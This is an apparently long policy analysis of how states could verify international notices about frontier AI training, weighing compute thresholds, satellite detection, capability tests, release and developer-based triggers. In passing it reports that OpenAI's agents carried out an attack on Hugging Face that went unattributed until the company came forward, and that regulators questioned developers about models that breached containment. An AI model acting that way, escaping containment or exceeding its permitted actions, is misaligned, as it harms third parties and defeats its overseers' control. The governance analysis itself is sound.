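Sales data also don't show how computing power is used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like identity checks on cloud customers. Erben and colleagues also suggest these checks, along with a register of large clusters and their owners. But a rival state would have to trust the government that kept the register.

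Satellite images can help a government estimate another country's computing capacity without that country's permission. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Coloured streaks in an image suggested that one building's cooling fans were turning, which is partly why Epoch AI judged the building to be operating. At 40% utilisation, the site could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days. Another government could conclude from this that Huawei is able to cross a 10^26 FLOP threshold, but not that it has trained any model there.

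By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* map covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses the same data, counts only three Chinese sites and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Intelligence agencies presumably know of more sites.

Small sites are hard to spot. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. They cite a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

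How much this matters depends on the compute threshold. The table assumes chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation:

| H100 equivalents | Visible to satellites? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, unless well hidden | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless hidden | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
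| 1,000 | Rarely | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 | No | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |

The draft agreement would ban training at 10^24 FLOP, a level that a 1,000-chip site could secretly pass in a month. The same site would need eight years to pass 10^26, and its model would be out of date by then. A higher threshold is therefore much easier to verify.

But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state could divide a run among several small sites. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, although it is unclear whether this can work at the frontier. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. A state might not need a secret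 site, since it could run undeclared training in a known data centre.

A model that performs too well for its declared compute would be another clue. Erben and colleagues suggest using test scores for spot checks. But if better methods cut the compute needed tenfold each year, a developer a year ahead of its rivals could declare its compute honestly and still have a model that seemed to have used ten times as much. Outsiders would also need access to the model to test it.

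Whistleblowers could reveal almost anything, including a training run at a known site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. How well they would work is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. EU law protects employees who report breaches to the authorities, but an employee who told a rival government about a secret training run would more likely be prosecuted as a spy. A treaty would therefore need to create a protected channel for such reports.

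### What works now and what nobody has built

Erben and colleagues judge that comparing the two counts is highly feasible, and that checking cloud records is technically feasible but legally difficult. They say the technology to monitor training end to end through the chips themselves is not yet available.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a scheme very close to a compute trigger. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would check that they had before providing the chips. The board considers this technically feasible. Its experts disagreed about how hard it would be to build verification into hardware for use between states. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic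 thought it was impossible.

The hardware mechanisms that would help a treaty most are mostly the least mature. Ansari's review of 20 such mechanisms rates billing records, rough power monitoring, trade data and physical inspections as usable now, while tamper-resistant counters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that developing on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

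Inspections are an exception, because they are both available and useful between states. The ban that Scher and colleagues propose includes challenge inspections, in which one state demands access to a suspicious site in another. States might accept weaker evidence for a notification agreement than for a ban, because missing a notice does less harm than missing a forbidden run.

### Checking what a model can do

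To find out whether a model can help build a biological weapon, another state needs either access to the model without its safeguards or an evaluator it trusts who has had that access. Satellite images and electricity bills don't reveal this capability. While the model remains inside the company, both options require the company's consent or a government's order.

After release, a foreign institute can test the model itself. It can test published weights thoroughly, but an online service may refuse dangerous requests or block the testers' account. In either case, the institute would learn only after release that the state should have given notice.

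States would keep their most dangerous test tasks secret, so they could not repeat each other's tests. If the United States reported that an unreleased model had scored below the agreed level, China would have neither the tasks nor the weights, so it would have to take the result on trust.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a partial solution called confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that shields data while the chip processes it. Both sides would inspect the testing program. The developer would then supply the model, the evaluator would supply the tasks, and each would see only the final score. The board warns that some states could probably still break in. It also suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together.

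A developer could still submit a weaker model than the one it was using. For Baker and colleagues, confirming which model, data and code a developer used is a separate task. A program that both sides approved in advance would also restrict testers, who often need to change their approach as they learn how a model behaves.

A state that wanted to avoid notifying others could avoid testing its models. Other governments could object only if they knew that an untested model existed, so they would still need a way to find undeclared training.

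### Seeing a release and seeing internal use

Anyone with an account can confirm a public release, so governments would only have to agree on whether the model was new. A release can also reveal that a state failed to report a training run under a compute trigger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes matching every public model to a training run that monitoring devices have verified. If each model had a match, an unreported run would be less likely, although according to the paper this reveals nothing about data centres without the devices. A simpler first step would be for states to compare public models with the notices they had received, and to ask for an explanation if a frontier model came from a country that had declared no large run.

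Internal use is very hard for another state to detect because chips do much the same work whether a model is answering customers or the company's own engineers. A power meter might show that the chips were running a finished model instead of training one, but not which model or for whom. The company's logs would show both, but they would also reveal much of its research.

Without the logs, other governments would have to depend on insiders, spies or accidents. Accidents are not very reliable either, because neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible until the company came forward.

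The likelihoods below are judgements from this evidence, as nobody has measured them:

| Trigger | Chance that others notice silence | Access needed to improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^26 FLOP | Moderate if the developer later releases the model, low otherwise | Cloud records, meters or inspections at large data centres |
| Training above 10^25 FLOP | Lower, since smaller sites are enough | The same at many more sites |
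| Capability | Very low before release, moderate afterwards | The model without safeguards, and time to test it |
| Public release | Nearly certain | None |
| Internal use | Very low | Company logs, interviews with staff or resident inspectors |

### Is the easiest trigger to verify the least useful?

The table suggests that public release is the easiest trigger to verify and a capability result is among the hardest. Yet governments would learn the most about the danger from a capability result, while a notice at public release would add little to what they could already see for themselves. Similarly, Baker and colleagues point out that verifying a limit on training compute does not show that the limit addresses the risk.

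A notice is most valuable when it reports something the receiving state could not have discovered alone, but such a notice is also hard for that state to check.

Timing, however, weakens the argument. The United States and the Soviet Union could detect each other's missile launches and still wanted 24 hours' notice. A training run may likewise be hidden when the notice is due and become obvious later. In the earlier example, outside customers get the model 172 days after the developer first expects it to cross the compute threshold. If the developer's government had stayed silent, other states could then test the model and start asking questions. They could estimate its compute only roughly, so they would have a strong case only if the model was far above the threshold. Still, a government whose companies intend to sell their models would gain little lasting secrecy by withholding notices.

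The argument holds for models that a developer never releases, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. No later event would necessarily reveal a failure to notify, and other states may have the most reason to worry about these models. Even weak detection could discourage a state from hiding many training runs. If others had an independent 20% chance of discovering each secret run, a state that hid five would have only about a one-in-three chance of keeping them all secret. But the chances might not be independent, since a state with one well-hidden data centre could use it for all five.

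## Combining the triggers

No single trigger is early, informative and easy to check. States could therefore use several together, either in sequence or as alternatives.

When the triggers are used in sequence, each prompts a further notice about the same model. When a developer plans a training run above the compute threshold, its government sends other states a short early notice. The government sends a fuller notice if tests later fail to rule out a dangerous ability, and a final one when the model is released. No notices are sent about a model that stays below the compute threshold.

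If the triggers are alternatives, any one of them is enough to require a notice. A small model can then qualify through its test results or its release.

### Misses and false alarms

The earlier example had 20 new models in a year, four of them dangerous. The test caught 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Suppose 12 of the 20 are above the compute threshold, including three of the four dangerous ones. To keep the comparison simple, the table leaves out release and counts only the fuller notices in the sequence.

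| Rule | Correct notices | False notices | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Test alone | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Sequence (compute, then test) | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Alternatives (compute or test) | 3.8 | 9.7 | 0.2 |

In the sequence, the test catches an average of 2.4 of the three large dangerous models, and nobody tests the small one. With alternatives, compute catches all three large ones and the test has an 80% chance of catching the small one. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect is general. Requiring both conditions produces at most as many false notices as either condition alone and at least as many misses, and the reverse is true when either condition is enough.

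The count of 1.6 misses understates how well the sequence performs, because other states also receive 12 early notices. Of the 1.6 missed models, an average of 0.6 are large ones those states have already heard about. Most of the 9.7 false notices under the alternatives are also fairly harmless, since they concern only compute.

The two arrangements also differ in who has to run tests. The sequence requires tests of the 12 large models, whose developers can probably afford them. Under the alternatives, the large models need a notice anyway, so tests matter only for the eight small ones. Their developers may have few testers and little desire to find a capability that would require a notice. In practice there would be far more than eight small models, and somebody would have to choose which ones to test.

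If the triggers apply in sequence, starting with compute, a developer can avoid every notice by staying below the compute threshold. If any one trigger is enough to require notice, the developer must also avoid a worrying test result and never release the model.

### Designs that start with compute

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the European Commission when they have decided how much compute to give a training run, again when training is complete, and again when the model is final. The first notice would describe the chips, how efficiently the developer expects to use them, how it estimated the compute, and the timetable. Erben and colleagues concede that this notice would be of limited use for assessing risk, because there would be no trained model yet.

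All three notices depend on the compute threshold. A test result could change what the later notices contain, but not whether the developer has to send them. Erben and colleagues do not settle what the regulator needs to know at each stage, or when a modified model counts as a new one, which would start the series of notices again.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four phases of domestic regulation, each of which could become stricter over time:

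| Phase | At first, companies would | Later, governments could |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Give notice of a planned frontier run | Require a risk assessment, and eventually approval |
| Security | Describe their protection against theft and attack | Set stricter standards |
| Data centres | Report large sites, large runs and large foreign cloud jobs | Have auditors receive usage reports and inspect sites |
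| Release | Share the results of their safety tests | Decide whether to allow the release |

Belfield would not require advance notice of a training run below the compute threshold, such as one for an efficient small model, but testers would still examine the finished model before release. Belfield does not explain how a regulator would find all the small models that need testing. Testers would not examine a model that its developer never releases, although a large one would still go through the risk assessment before training.

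Belfield also expects notification between governments to develop from this. The national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, would want to tell one another, for example, that a company intended to start training on 1 September. This would be very close to the early notice in a sequence. But the network Belfield describes consisted of the United States, several of its allies and the EU. It had no Chinese member, so it would not have covered notification between the United States and China, where notice matters most.

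Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The design is a sequence with much heavier duties than notification, and it has the same weakness, because a model below the threshold gets no audit.

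Scholefield and colleagues also report an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. If Righetti is right, the second stage of a sequence would be better at clearing models than at proving them dangerous. The argument assumes that testers have drawn out the model's full ability, which they often fail to do.

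Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review use several compute thresholds instead of different triggers. One would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP altogether. The campaign group PauseAI's threshold depends partly on whether developers expect a model's capabilities to exceed those of GPT-4. Developers can make this forecast before training, but PauseAI acknowledges that capabilities are hard to predict. GPT-4, released in 2023, also quickly became an outdated benchmark.

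### Using tests to move the compute threshold

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs worldwide. They reject tests as the main trigger because a test cannot reveal a danger that nobody thought to look for. Instead, they would use tests to adjust the compute threshold. When a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model had needed, an expert panel could lower the threshold.

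Suppose the first model to reach a certain score took 10^26 FLOP to train, and a later model reached it with 2 × 10^25. The panel might then lower the threshold to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. States would no longer have to agree in advance on how fast training methods will improve, because they could respond to what developers had achieved.

However, the correction would come only after the efficient model that prompted it had been built, and no state would have had to give notice of that model. The lower threshold would also cover developers with less efficient methods, whose models might be quite ordinary.

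Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a broad set of capability tests for this purpose, rather than tests for particular dangers. A broad score might barely rise if a small model became exceptionally good only at hacking. They do not specify which tests to use, and recommend a substantial safety margin until testing improves.

### The EU's power to designate a model

EU law comes closer to alternative triggers, because exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, and tests can also establish this. Article 51 lets the European Commission designate other models it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

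The duty to notify applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, even one below the compute threshold. So a developer whose small model matched the most advanced models in tests would have to notify the Commission. But a small model that was outstanding only at hacking might not match them overall, and its developer could argue that it didn't have to notify.

Designation is meant for cases like this. The criteria in *Annex 13*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, begin with parameter count, training data and compute. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A small hacking model could score highly on autonomy and tools. The Commission has to make an overall assessment rather than rely on any single criterion.

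A trigger based on the number of users can give quite different results. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the JRC, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Some risks, such as bias, grow with reach even if the model is well behind the frontier. Using reach as a criterion makes sense for regulating the EU market, but other governments would gain little from advance notice of a popular chatbot with unremarkable capabilities.

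Designation also does not work as a notice, because the Commission must already know about a model to designate it. *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* (ai-act-law.eu) allows designation once the Commission "becomes aware" of a risky model that nobody has notified it about. The Commission appointed its scientific panel in June 2026. That autumn, according to the European Commission, the panel contributed to questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were useful but came after the incidents they covered. The companies had to answer questions about every case in which a model had breached containment, and explain whether the EU was affected and what they had changed.

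This power may not cover models used only inside a company, because the AI Act definition that the European Commission has to apply exempts models used for research before they enter the market.

States could copy the idea without creating an authority above themselves by having a panel of experts, like the Espoo Convention's, decide whether a state should have given notice of a particular model. An Espoo panel normally takes two months, which would be a long time if the model was already on sale. A state would also need to suspect that notice was due before it could bring a case.

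### Triggers based on the developer

All these designs depend on identifying a particular model. The duty could instead depend on the developer's research spending, revenue or total computing capacity. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues that rules based on models and rules based on how people use them both face serious objections. It adds that rules about use can be as burdensome as rules about models, and often more so.

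The main argument for a developer-based trigger is that it still works when training methods change. A company that spends billions on AI research remains covered whether it trains one large model, merges ten smaller ones or continuously updates the same model. It cannot escape by moving computation into a category that the rules exclude, and it is covered even if it never releases anything. The facts that the trigger depends on are also fairly stable. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 already use a revenue test to decide which developers have the heaviest duties.

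The main objection is that none of these facts shows when a particular model becomes dangerous. A company may pass a revenue threshold in March and train a model that can break into hospital computer systems in October. Other states would learn in March that the company was large, which they probably already knew, and would get no second notice in October.

Regular reports could partly solve this. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes US federal rules that would require large developers to report confidentially every three months on how far they had automated AI research, and to report any material change within four business days. If states shared such reports, the developer-based trigger would determine who reports and the material change would determine when. But governments would have to agree on which changes are material, and whether a new model counts as one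 depends on what it can do.

Each measure of size has its own problems:

- Revenue misses a laboratory that has nothing on sale, including a government's own.
- Spending is difficult to compare because companies may or may not include salaries and failed experiments. Erben and colleagues raise this problem for thresholds based on a model's training cost. They also cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.35-fold a year, so a fixed budget would buy about 4.5 times as much after five years.
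- Computing capacity shows what a developer could train, but not what it has trained.

President Biden's 2023 order included a capacity trigger alongside its threshold for training runs. Companies had to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, which is the peak speed of the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. Satellites can usually spot a site of that size, so another country could check some of the reports. The order would not have covered a cluster of 10,000 such chips, although a training run on one could reach the EU threshold within a month.

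### Three models under each rule

Three hypothetical models show what each arrangement would reveal. Suppose the compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP and notice is due ten days before training. The capability trigger applies when testers cannot rule out a dangerous ability, and the deployment trigger applies when the first outside customers get access.

Model A is the earlier example run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. It has ordinary abilities, and its developer releases it on day 162. Model B is an efficient model trained on 10,000 chips for 17 days, using about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and is very good at hacking. Model C has the same compute and schedule as Model A, but it is also dangerously good at hacking, and its developer uses it only internally.

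After pre-training, all three models follow the intervals in the earlier timeline. On day 62 for Model B and day 135 for Model C, testers would therefore find that they could not rule out a dangerous ability. Model B's first customers would get access on day 89.

| Rule | Model A: large, ordinary | Model B: small, dangerous | Model C: internal, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | Other states, day −10 | Nobody | Other states, day −10 |
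| Capability alone | Nobody | Other states, day 62 | Other states, day 135 |
| Deployment alone | Other states, day 162 | Other states, day 89 | Nobody |
| Sequence | Other states, short notice on day −10 and final notice on day 162 | Nobody | Other states, short notice on day −10 and fuller notice on day 135 |
| Any one trigger, one notice | Other states, day −10 | Other states, day 62 | Other states, day −10 |

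Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP would not change any of these results. With a compute trigger alone, other states would receive the same notice about Models A and C, even though only C is dangerous. Under the sequence, they can distinguish A from C on day 135 but never receive a notice about Model B. If one notice is enough, they receive one about Model B 27 days before its release but never learn what testers found in Model C.

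States could avoid both gaps by requiring a notice when the first trigger applies, whichever it is, and a further notice whenever another applies. Model B would then require notices on days 62 and 89, and Model C on days −10 and 135.

In the case of Model A, a smaller problem is that other states hear about a very large run on day −10 and then nothing until day 162, although the company's tests may have been reassuring weeks earlier. A one-line notice that testing was complete and had found nothing serious would let them turn their attention to other models.

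The table also assumes that every developer tests its models properly. If Model B's developer had not tested for hacking, other states would have heard nothing until day 89. If Model C had been as small as Model B and its developer had not tested it, none of the rules would have revealed it. A trigger at the first use of tools would have revealed it on day 17, but that trigger would be the hardest to check.

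Under EU law, the Commission would receive a notice about Model A. It could designate Model B if it learned that the model existed, and it might have no power over Model C. A revenue test would probably cover the developer of Models A and C, which can afford 100,000 chips. Model B's developer might be too small.

### More notices, more disclosure and more disputes

A combination would produce more paperwork. About 32 new models are forecast to exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If each led to three notices, recipients would get about 96 that year, or nearly two a week. That would still be manageable, particularly if most were short. The burden on companies would depend largely on whether governments asked for the same information. Belfield points out that companies will not want to provide slightly different information in a dozen ways, and expects this to push governments towards common rules. States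 could use one file for each model and add to it at every stage.

Disclosure is harder to deal with. A rival would learn from a series of notices when a developer started a model, how the tests went and when it plans to launch. A sequence can limit this by requiring sensitive details only when a test raises concern. Model A's developer would reveal the approximate size and dates of its run and little else. For Model C, however, rivals would learn from the fuller notice that a powerful hacking model existed and had not been released, which could invite theft. A government might break the agreement rather than send that notice.

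Each additional trigger also gives states something else to dispute. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a state might want to verify separate claims about the properties of a training run, the use of safety tests, the results of evaluations and the later uses of a model. Evaluations are the least useful of these for settling a dispute. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's safety institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a model as safe.

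How much a dispute matters depends on how the treaty connects the triggers. If each notice depends on the one before it, a disagreement over whether a run used 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could delay every later notice. If the notices are independent, a disagreement about a test result leaves the duties based on compute and release in place. States could start with the compute and release notices and add a capability notice once they agree on how to test for capability.

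More triggers also give other governments more ways to discover a missing notice. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue more generally in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. But no combination of triggers would by itself give those governments the company records they would need to check on a model like C.
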